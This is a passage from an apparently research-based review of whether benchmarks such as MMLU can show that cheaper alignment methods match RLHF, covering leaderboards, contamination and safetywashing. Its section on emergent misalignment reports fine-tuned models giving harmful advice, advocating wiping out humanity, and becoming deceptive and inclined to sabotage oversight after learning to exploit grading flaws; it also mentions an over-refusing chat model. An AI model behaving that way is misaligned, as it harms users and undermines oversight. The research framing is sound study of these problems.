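- The researchers split the older models into two groups of copies and trained only one group on the practice data, for a single pass. Its MMLU scores rose by 8.6 points on average and its GSM8K scores by 22.3, slightly more than the gaps between older and newer models. When both groups then received the full practice, the difference disappeared.
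- They changed the format of the questions and left the content alone. With cloze scoring, which compares the probability of each answer's text without listing the options, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell from about seven points to less than one. ARC and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, and on those tests newer models had no clear lead. Rewriting them as lettered multiple-choice questions created a lead of 11 to 12 points.

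If newer models led only because they knew more, they should have kept their lead when the format changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the usual MMLU score mixes knowledge with skill at answering multiple-choice questions. This is indirect evidence about SFT, because the cloze experiment compared newer models with older ones rather than the same model before and after practice. The models may also have learned some facts from the 100,000 practice questions.

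Still, format practice is a plausible explanation for much of Llama 2's gain. Ivison and colleagues gave the base model no worked examples, so only the prompt indicated that a letter should come next. Tülu 2's SFT data drew on FLAN v2, a large compilation of classic language tasks, which would have given the model practice at answering set questions briefly. Llama 2 Chat gained less, about one point over the base model, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observe that chat models from early and mid-2023 were built more to please users than to score well on benchmarks. Format practice also explains why DPO then changed the MMLU score so little, since SFT had already taught the format and the preference pairs contained few new facts.

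This matters for parity claims because two models tuned from the same base may have had different amounts of practice with multiple-choice questions. Suppose a cheap method uses SFT data with many such questions, while the RLHF model it competes with was tuned only on conversations. The first model could gain several points on MMLU that have nothing to do with how well its method aligns a model, and those points could hide a real loss of knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training both models on the same practice questions before testing them. When they did this with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, the gap between newer and older ones again closed. The adjusted scores are better for comparing what two models know, but less useful for describing the assistants people will use, because the extra training changes the models.

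SFT should raise MMLU scores less in recent models than it did in Llama 2. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, newer models gained comparatively little from practice. Olmo 3 illustrates why, because its base training already includes a stage with data chosen to improve mathematics, code and answers to general knowledge questions.

### Reasoning scores respond more to training

On reasoning benchmarks, post-training can change scores by tens of points. In Li's study, the best version of reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 31.2% to 58.0%, while the model's average on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande rose by 0.2 points. Ivison and colleagues started with an SFT model that scored 46% on GSM8K. PPO raised that to 53% with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to 58% with a 70-billion-parameter one, and to 62% when the prompts came from GSM8K's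 own training set. The models that scored 53% and 58% on GSM8K scored 56.0% and 55.4% on MMLU.

Ettinger and colleagues' results show the same contrast between two more capable models, each with 32 billion parameters. One is the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen 2.5 on worked solutions from R1, DeepSeek's much larger model.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 Instruct (%) | DeepSeek's reasoning model (%) | Difference (points) |
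|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.7 | 70.3 | +54.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.9 | 79.5 | +29.6 |
| GPQA | 44.6 | 61.8 | +17.2 |
| MATH | 80.2 | 92.6 | +12.4 |
| MMLU | 84.6 | 88.0 | +3.4 |
| PopQA | 28.0 | 26.7 | −1.3 |

MMLU left less room for improvement than AIME, so it is fairer to compare the share of errors that the reasoning model avoided. It avoided about 65% of errors on AIME, 63% on MATH, 31% on GPQA and 22% on MMLU. There was no gain on PopQA, which mostly tests recall. The share was roughly higher on tests that need more reasoning. GPQA counts as a knowledge benchmark, but its questions are hard enough that reasoning helps, so a tie between siblings is less predictable on GPQA than on MMLU.

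Reasoning training does not always have such a large effect. In Tülu 3, RLVR added between 0 and 3.3 points on GSM8K. On MATH it added 1.7 points at 8B, 0.7 at 70B and 7.4 at 405B, though nearly half of the 405B gain only recovered points lost during DPO. How much a reasoning score can move depends on what the model learned in earlier stages. These models had already trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems during SFT, and the larger ones scored above 93% on GSM8K before RLVR began.

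How far scores move also depends on how closely the training resembles the test. In Li's experiment, methods that differed by 19 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, though both are mathematics tests. Two methods may tie on a reasoning benchmark because neither trained on anything like it, so a tie is more informative when both trained on similar problems.

A large gain from RLVR may not be a gain in reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues cite two findings from models whose pretraining data are secret. In one, random rewards improved scores as much as correct ones, which can happen if the model saw the test problems during earlier training. In the other, correcting the prompt template helped more than reinforcement learning. To rule out earlier exposure, they released versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to RLVR, using training problems they had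 checked against all of the pretraining data.

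## Whether the scores register worse behaviour, and which tests do

The least safe of Ivison and colleagues' 14 sibling models tied for the highest MMLU score, but nobody had set out to make it unsafe. A more direct check is to test whether scores fall in models that researchers have deliberately made to behave worse. Research on emergent misalignment has produced many such models.

### Training a model to behave badly

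Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

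Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with better controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, with three random seeds per set, and gave every copy 44 test prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

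The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. All of them started from the same model and saw the same questions, so the wrong answers must have caused the misalignment. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

How often such models misbehave varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned replies 27%, 35% and 27% of the time for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data respectively, using test prompts from outside those subjects. Some of this misbehaviour may come from fine-tuning itself. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on two harmless datasets and still counted 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent replies as misaligned. Another team had found a rate of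 4.0% after training on flawed code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that part of the effect may reflect surface features of the training data and choices in the evaluation. A misalignment rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate after harmless fine-tuning before it counts as evidence.

### What happened to the capability scores

Domingues and colleagues made that comparison and measured capability at the same time. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. They tested these for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice, with about 400 prompts for each kind. They did not count prompts on the same subject as a model's training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice could not look broadly misaligned just by giving more of it.

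For each behaviour, they measured the shift as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad replies before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. A rise from 20% to 40% gives a shift of 0.25, because the model has used up a quarter of the room it had to get worse.

The capability score averages three tests: 500 science questions from ARC's challenge set, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval. Each figure below is an average over the 13 datasets.

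| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability change (points) | Change in share of coherent replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

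Seven of the eight models became more misaligned. The capability scores of five of those seven stayed within the 2.5-point change that the *Bioalignment* paper treated as harmless, and four scored slightly higher than before. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest shift towards misalignment but lost less than two points. A developer looking only at capability scores would have had no reason to suspect most of these models.

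For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These controls hardly shifted, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training on these prompts causes the shift regardless of the answers.

A fall in capability is a poor guide to how much worse a model behaves. Of the two models that lost capability, Ministral lost more and also became the most misaligned, although Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its shift may be lost ability rather than changed behaviour. The other, Gemma 3 4B, lost nearly six points but shifted slightly less than Qwen3 8B, which gained a point.

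The capability scores also did not reflect a loss of coherence that any user would notice. After the harmful training, Qwen3 8B gave coherent replies to the behavioural prompts much less often, yet its capability average rose. The ARC part of that average did not require the model to write anything.

These results are limited because Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and the capability tests are small enough that the choice of questions alone could move the average by about a point. Averaging over 13 datasets may also hide a larger loss on one of them. ARC is easier than MMLU, but the two test similar things, and MMLU probably would not have detected a change that ARC, GSM8K and IFEval together did not. Models stripped of their safety training can likewise keep their benchmark scores.

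### Why knowledge can survive the change

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for emergent misalignment that would also account for the stable scores. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature corresponded to what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed such replies. They had trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, so the feature was probably in the model before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

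If harmful training mainly strengthens a character that the model already had, there is little reason to expect it to erase facts about chemistry or law. The finding that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour also supports this. It is still an inference, because the toxic persona experiments measured behaviour rather than knowledge.

Training loss doesn't reveal worse behaviour either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment mostly grew as the loss on the training data fell, and a lower loss is usually taken to mean that training was more successful.

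### Safety tests that follow capability

Replacing MMLU with a safety benchmark is the obvious remedy, but some safety benchmarks largely measure capability too. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely the two are related:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
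2. They found the first principal component of these scores, which is the weighting of the 12 benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. A model's capability score is Σ w_j · z_j, where z_j is its rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is the weight of that benchmark.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed.

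The single capability score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. For every test in the following table, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Good replies in conversation, as judged by a language model | 79% |
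| Chatbot Arena | Replies that volunteers prefer | 62% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

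For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 68% on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability, so a developer could train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. Some safety benchmarks correlated negatively with capability. More capable models were more sycophantic, for example, so a buyer who chose among these models by general capability would have tended to pick one that flattered its users.

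All of these correlations come from models built on different base models, from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. Pretraining accounts for most of the differences in ability among them, and almost any test that requires ability will rank them in roughly the same order. Siblings share their pretraining, so it can't make tests agree on how to rank them. For example, despite TruthfulQA's high correlation with capability, written answers to it separated Ivison and colleagues' siblings far more clearly than MMLU did.

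Ren and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Brier score, a measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are. For a model that is right a share a of the time and always reports confidence c, the score is

Brier = (a − c)² + a · (1 − a)

and lower is better. The first term measures calibration and the second depends only on accuracy. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Accuracy term | Brier score |
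|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sibling B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Model with a stronger base | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The third model has the best score because its accuracy term is so small, even though sibling A is better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score on MMLU questions had a 96% correlation with accuracy. Between siblings A and B, the accuracy term cancels, so the whole difference in their scores comes from calibration. A test can therefore be misleading on a leaderboard but good for comparing two methods on the same base model.

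Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant would solve the problem, but they doubt that researchers will keep doing so once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer tests with the capability component removed, such as calibration error on its own. This is sensible advice for public leaderboards, but researchers testing a new alignment method need it less because they can use the same base model for both sides of the comparison.

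### What LIMA and URIAL measured

The idea that knowledge comes from pretraining and survives almost any fine-tuning is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed. The hypothesis holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If this is right, siblings should tie on knowledge tests however they behave. Emergent misalignment fits the hypothesis fairly well, since harmful data can change how a model replies without changing what it knows. It also shows that a change that is superficial in this sense can be dangerous.

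Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a few good examples should then be enough. They made LIMA by using SFT to train LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They selected most of these from forums and how-to guides and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers compared replies to 300 prompts and rated LIMA's as equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

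These figures are weak evidence about SFT compared with RLHF, because DaVinci003 and GPT-4 had different base models from LIMA. They also count ties in LIMA's favour, so GPT-4's reply was preferred 57% of the time. The only other model in the comparison with LIMA's base was a version of LLaMA 65B trained with SFT on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, and LIMA beat it. That is good evidence for choosing training data carefully, but it doesn't help compare SFT with RLHF because neither model was trained with RLHF.

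The preference test also provided little evidence about safety. Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA separately on 30 sensitive prompts, and it replied safely to 24, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. Its training data contained 13 examples of this kind. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial.

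URIAL, the prompt that Lin and colleagues wrote for base models, allows a cleaner comparison because the tuned and untuned models share a base. GPT-4 graded replies to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded the safety of replies to 200 harmful ones. The average covers all six qualities.

| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
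| Llama 2 7B base, plain prompt | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.09 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Vicuna 7B (SFT) | 4.43 | 4.33 | 4.60 | 4.46 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B base, plain prompt | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
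| Llama 2 70B Chat (RLHF) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

Unlike MMLU, this test can distinguish an RLHF model from its base model. Llama 2 7B Chat scores 1.6 points higher on average than the plainly prompted base model, and 3.4 points higher on safety. The test therefore has assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference, which a claim of parity requires. A different prompt closes most of the gap without any training.

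The average can still hide a difference. Vicuna and Llama 2 7B Chat average 4.46 and 4.47, but Vicuna is more helpful and Llama 2 7B Chat, the RLHF model, is safer. Judged by the average alone, SFT could appear to match RLHF.

### Where judged replies mislead

Lin and colleagues split the grade into separate qualities because a single overall judgment tends to favour long and polite replies. This helps, but URIAL's example replies copy the friendly, list-based style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which also did the grading. Some of URIAL's advantage may come from these models giving higher scores to replies in their own style. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that a confident style can keep both human and machine judges from noticing factual errors.

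The human checks on the grading only partly address this concern. Human preferences matched those of the GPT judges 87.8% of the time, and annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations. But people who miss an error in a well-written reply may also approve a well-written explanation of why the reply is good.

The safety grades have two further problems. Both RLHF models reached the maximum of 5.00, so the grades cannot rank them. The 200 prompts were also designed to test harmlessness, so a model that refused every request would do very well. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, a failure that the safety grade does not measure. A safety test also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, like those in Ivison and colleagues' safety score.

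An answer key can remove some of the judge's discretion. In one of the sycophancy tests Domingues and colleagues used, the model sees a question with a correct answer already given, and the user then says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The judge, given the correct answer, checks whether the model abandons it. The tests for deception, discrimination and hallucination also supply a reference. Two judges from different companies grade each reply, though only one person checked their grades.

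Fine-tunes that look alike on a general measure of misalignment often differ on these tests. Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 models the eight questions usually used in this research. The resulting misalignment rate correlated well with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84). But 68% of pairs of models with identical rates differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code made models more discriminatory, even though their average misalignment rate on the eight questions was zero.

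Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to exploit flaws in the grading of real programming tasks. The models did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Like MMLU, a behavioural test can therefore miss worse behaviour if it measures the wrong thing.

### Designing an informative comparison

A study that could support a claim of parity with RLHF would need at least five models with the same base:

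| Model | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The untuned base model | Shows how much RLHF improves each test score |
| The RLHF model | Sets the standard |
| The model trained with the new method | Is the subject of the claim |
| A deliberately worse model, such as the RLHF model after training on bad advice | Must score clearly lower on the tests |
| Its twin, trained on good answers to the same questions | Shows whether the bad advice or the extra training lowered the score |

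The untuned model needs two rounds of testing, one with a plain prompt and one with a prompt like URIAL's.

Researchers have to confirm that a model trained to behave worse actually does. The 13 harmful datasets left Qwen3.8 27B almost unchanged, possibly because the fine-tuning technique reached only part of its unusual architecture. Researchers should also avoid making the test too easy. Wang and colleagues' model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, and a test that catches this may still miss an assistant that has become slightly more sycophantic. Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment depends on the fraction of wrong answers in the training data, so researchers could train a series of models with different fractions. The mildest model that the tests reliably catch would show how small a difference they can detect.

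Each method also needs several training runs. If both methods have n runs, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is roughly

SE = √(2σ_run² / n + σ_q²)

where σ_run is the spread between repeated runs of one method and σ_q is the error in the difference that comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose, with invented values, that σ_run is 3 points and σ_q is 1.5.

| Design | Standard error (points) | 95% interval after a tie (points) |
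|---|---|---|
| One run per method | 4.5 | ±8.8 |
| One run per method, ten times as many prompts | 4.3 | ±8.4 |
| Five runs per method | 2.4 | ±4.7 |

If the acceptable margin is set at five points in advance, only the five-run design could rule out a larger shortfall. Extra prompts hardly help, because they don't reduce the error from relying on a single run. The intervals would be somewhat wider if the researchers had to estimate σ_run from the same five runs.

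Evaluators should report a result and a margin for each behaviour, since an average could hide a loss in honesty behind a gain in helpfulness. They must use the same system prompt and tools for both methods, and should ideally repeat the tests with a second set-up. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, gave three leading models the same instruction to help users check their answers. The instruction raised one model's score for this behaviour to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. Two alignment methods could therefore tie under one system prompt but not under another.

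Vishwarupe and colleagues also audited 16 alignment benchmarks and found none that scored whether a reply helps the user verify it. Researchers who want to test this in a medical or legal assistant would have to write the test themselves.

MMLU is still useful in this design as a check for lost knowledge. Researchers should also run it on the deliberately worse model, because if that model has lost knowledge, the behavioural tests may be detecting ignorance rather than bad behaviour.

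## What the Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking of fine-tunes measured

Between 2023 and 2025, the Open LLM Leaderboard was a much cheaper way to compare open fine-tunes than a study with five models and several training runs per method. Hugging Face ran the same tests on the models people submitted and ranked them by average score. Papers on alignment methods used these tests too, as Chen and colleagues did for SPIN, so weaknesses in the ranking also affect parity claims.

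### From launch to retirement

The leaderboard opened in 2023, and its first version eventually had six tests: ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K. Each test counted for a sixth of the average, regardless of its number of questions. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the later change of tests, reports that the leaderboard had two million visitors in a year.

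By 2024 the best models' scores on these tests had bunched together, and MMLU's answer key was known to contain mistakes. In June of that year Hugging Face switched to six harder tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, the hardest problems from MATH, a selection of difficult tasks called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and MuSR, which tests reasoning in several steps.

Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models. In a post on the company's site on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called the leaderboard retired and recommended more specialised ones, such as those for vision models, reward models and agents. burtenshaw also argued that sharing the work across the community is more sustainable than relying on a single company.

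### The case for one public ranking

The leaderboard's best feature was that it ran every model on the same tests under the same conditions. This removed the differences in software and prompts that make published scores hard to compare. It also gave hobbyists and small teams a score they could compare with a large company's. One person who replied to burtenshaw's post complained that the remaining leaderboards mostly cover models from big providers.

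Anyone could also check the results. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds 7,059 public datasets from the first version, most with detailed results for one model. Much of the criticism below depends on these records or on those from the second version, and would have been much harder to make if Hugging Face had published only final averages.

Even with a fair procedure, readers can't use the ranking to compare training methods unless they also know how much of each score came from the fine-tuning.

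### The base model behind each score

Two models on the leaderboard often had different base models. Their base scores b then don't cancel as they do between siblings, so the gap includes more than the training effects m and the errors e:

s_A − s_B = (b_A − b_B) + (m_A − m_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model that averages 70% and lowers its score by one point, while another fine-tunes one that averages 60% and raises its score by three. The first fine-tuned model scores six points higher than the second, although only the second developer's training raised the score. The base model is a confounder because it affects the score and differs between the methods being compared.

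Controlling for the base model requires knowing which one each fine-tune came from. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, started with 4,576 models from the leaderboard's second version. The leaderboard had a column for the base model, but it usually listed another fine-tune, so they searched each model's name for a base model. Where that failed, they used the model's architecture and number of parameters. They excluded models without a confident match, which left 3,360. Their main results come from more than 1,500 of these, built on a few popular base models.

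Across the whole leaderboard, three principal components captured about 97% of the variation in the six scores, which suggests that three underlying abilities could explain nearly all of it. When the fine-tunes of each base model were analysed separately, the components were nearly identical for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but clearly different for Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and the smallest Qwen2.5. A pattern found in the full ranking may therefore not hold among fine-tunes of the same base model.

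Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models tuned from Qwen2.5 14B and predicted them from the remaining data. Their predictions were more accurate when based only on other fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 14B than when based on the entire leaderboard, even though the leaderboard had far more data.

They also estimated how much fine-tuning contributes to a BBH score, with the equation

BBH ≈ L / (1 + exp(−k · (log C − log C₀))) + αT + b₀

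where C is the compute used in pretraining, T is 1 for a fine-tuned model and 0 for a base model, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is an S-shaped curve that rises with compute. The estimate of α was −1.7, so fine-tuned models scored slightly lower on average than base models with the same compute, while scores across all models spanned roughly 50 points. The equation explained 57% of the variation. That leaves room for differences between training methods, but also for differences in pretraining data that compute doesn't capture.

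Fine-tuning had much larger effects on some of the other tests. The following table gives each base model's score, then the average score of its instruction-tuned versions on the leaderboard, excluding those specialised in mathematics.

| Base model | MMLU-Pro (%) | BBH (%) | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33 → 35 | 46 → 51 | 12 → 53 | 5 → 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41 → 41 | 53 → 59 | 16 → 57 | 13 → 17 |
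| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 → 43 | 54 → 52 | 33 → 61 | 23 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53 → 49 | 61 → 64 | 36 → 82 | 29 → 55 |

MMLU-Pro scores changed by at most four points, and the four base models kept their order. IFEval scores rose by 28 to 46 points. MATH scores rose by 26 points for Qwen2.5 14B and four for Gemma, so the same kind of training can look very effective or nearly useless depending on the base model. Jin and colleagues recommend that studies of post-training state which base models their results apply to.

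Jin and colleagues also proposed that general ability improves instruction following, which in turn improves advanced mathematics. To test the second step, they fine-tuned four base models on IFEval prompts. IFEval scores rose by 17 to 47 points. MATH scores rose by five points in one Qwen model and three in the other, stayed the same in Llama 3 8B and fell by one point in Gemma, which is weak support for a general causal link. The paper limits its causal claims to two Llama and two Qwen2.5 base models because the fitted relationships often failed elsewhere.

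### Gaps too small to support a rank

Restricting the ranking to models with the same base removes the confounder. The remaining differences are often so small that chance could explain them.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured how often this happened. They had question-by-question results for 395 models from the first version, and compared each model with the next one below it from another developer. For each of the 394 pairs they calculated

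z = (difference in average score) / (standard error of the difference)

with the standard error reflecting the choice of test questions. By the usual standard, z must exceed 1.645 to count as evidence that the higher-ranked model is better. Only three pairs passed. The median z was 0.17, and 95% of the values were at or below 0.78.

Based on the sizes of the six tests, the standard error of the difference between two unrelated models' averages was roughly 0.4 points. On that estimate, the median gap between neighbours was about 0.07 points, while a gap of about 0.7 would have been needed to pass. The 395 models were a small part of the leaderboard, which had thousands of models in the same range of scores, so typical gaps between neighbours on the full leaderboard must have been smaller still.

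This result concerns models in adjacent places, which are the hardest to tell apart. It doesn't show that adjacent models were equally good, or that a model in tenth place was no better than one in three-hundredth. The ranking is exact for the questions on the test, but people normally use a test to predict how models will do on other questions, and for that purpose most one-place differences meant very little.

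### Choosing the best of several attempts

The standard errors above assume that a developer made one model and submitted it. If the developer tested several privately and submitted the highest scorer, its score will tend to be too high, because it was probably lucky as well as good. Before one release, Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a different leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, and published the best. Nobody knows how many models developers tested privately before submitting to the Open LLM Leaderboard. Yang and Chen use 27 only as a reference value.

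The size of the effect depends on how similar the attempts are. If k models are equally good, the best one's score will exceed their true level by an average of

σ · √(1 − ρ) · m_k

where σ is the standard error of one model's score, ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, and m_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 attempts m_k is about 2.0. With σ at 0.4 points, the formula gives these gains from selection alone:

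| Correlation between the attempts | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 0.92 | 0.23 |

Even the smallest gain is about three times the estimated median gap between neighbours.

Fine-tunes of the same base model make correlated errors because they share most of what determines whether they can answer a question. If the base model didn't learn a fact in pretraining, its fine-tunes will usually lack it too, and if it learned a misconception, they will tend to repeat it. Yang and Chen confirmed this by training several families of models and comparing their answers on MMLU and GSM8K. Within families trained with SFT, the median correlation between two models' answers was between 0.73 and 0.90. Ten models trained from one Qwen model with DPO had a median correlation of 0.96, which Yang and Chen attribute to how little preference training changes a model. Such models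 are therefore almost certain to tie on MMLU.

However, the leaderboard ranked models by an average of test scores, and siblings can agree on most questions while their averages vary more independently. In one family of Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, the correlation between siblings was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the average of the two tests, MMLU and GSM8K. Luck largely evens out over MMLU's 14,042 questions, but GSM8K has only 1,319 and accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average. The siblings' errors correlated at 0.94 on MMLU and only 0.40 on GSM8K. A developer who submitted the best of several siblings would mostly have been selecting for luck on GSM8K.

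The estimate also depends on what is treated as the random sample. When Yang and Chen used MMLU's 57 subjects instead of its individual questions, the correlation between the averages rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Choosing different subjects would change the MMLU score much more than choosing different questions within the same subjects, and sibling models share their strong and weak subjects.

Because the real number of attempts is unknown, Yang and Chen calculated how many attempts there could have been with a published lead still supported. Among the 395 models, the top model's lead stayed supported with up to 17 attempts if the attempts' scores correlated at 0.56 or more, but with only eight after a stricter allowance for uncertainty in the other inputs. The third-ranked model's lead lost its support at three attempts. The fourth-ranked model in their second-version data, however, kept its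 support at 27 attempts under every adjustment they tried.

### Contamination and merged models

A score can also be too high because a model has learned the test rather than the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination, and usually mean that the training data included test questions. All of the leaderboard's tests were public, so developers could easily train on them by accident or on purpose. Hugging Face kept a discussion of contamination pinned on the leaderboard's forum.

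In the IFEval experiment by Jin and colleagues, training Llama 3 8B on the test's own prompts raised its IFEval score by 38 points. A developer could gain more than six points on a six-test average this way. The model's MMLU-Pro score did not change.

Searching for test questions in the training data often isn't possible, because few developers publish that data. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its result instead, as a higher score than a model's performance on similar questions would predict. Their method works as follows:

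1. They choose a reference test that resembles the original. It can contain the original questions in other words, new questions of the same kind, or questions from another test of the same ability.
2. They run 20 models from established developers on both tests and fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its reference score.
3. They run the suspect model on both tests. The estimated contamination is δ = S − H(S_ref), where S is its original score, S_ref its reference score and H the fitted curve.
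4. They resample the questions and the reference models many times to find out how easily chance could produce a δ that large.

In the researchers' example, a model scores 60% on the reference test, which predicts a score of 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. To validate the method, the researchers deliberately contaminated dozens of models. The method detected 98% of those that had learned the test questions without improving on new ones of the same kind.

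Dekoninck and colleagues then tested the three highest-ranked models with 7 billion parameters on the leaderboard as of 4 May 2024.

| Model | GSM8K score (%) | Excess over new GSM8K-style questions (points) | Excess over a different mathematics test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment26-7B | 74.5 | 7.6 | 29.7 |
| Mistroll-7B-v2.2 | 74.5 | 7.3 | 29.3 |
| Multi_verse_model | 74.7 | 7.2 | 29.8 |

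An excess of seven points on GSM8K adds about 1.2 to a six-test average, far more than the typical gap between neighbouring models. The excess is uncertain, with lower bounds of about three points, but all three results were statistically significant. The larger figures in the last column are harder to interpret because models can work through a problem in writing on GSM8K but had to choose between options immediately on the other test, MathQA. Small models that depend on written reasoning will look contaminated in this comparison even if they aren't. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, had an excess of 36 points.

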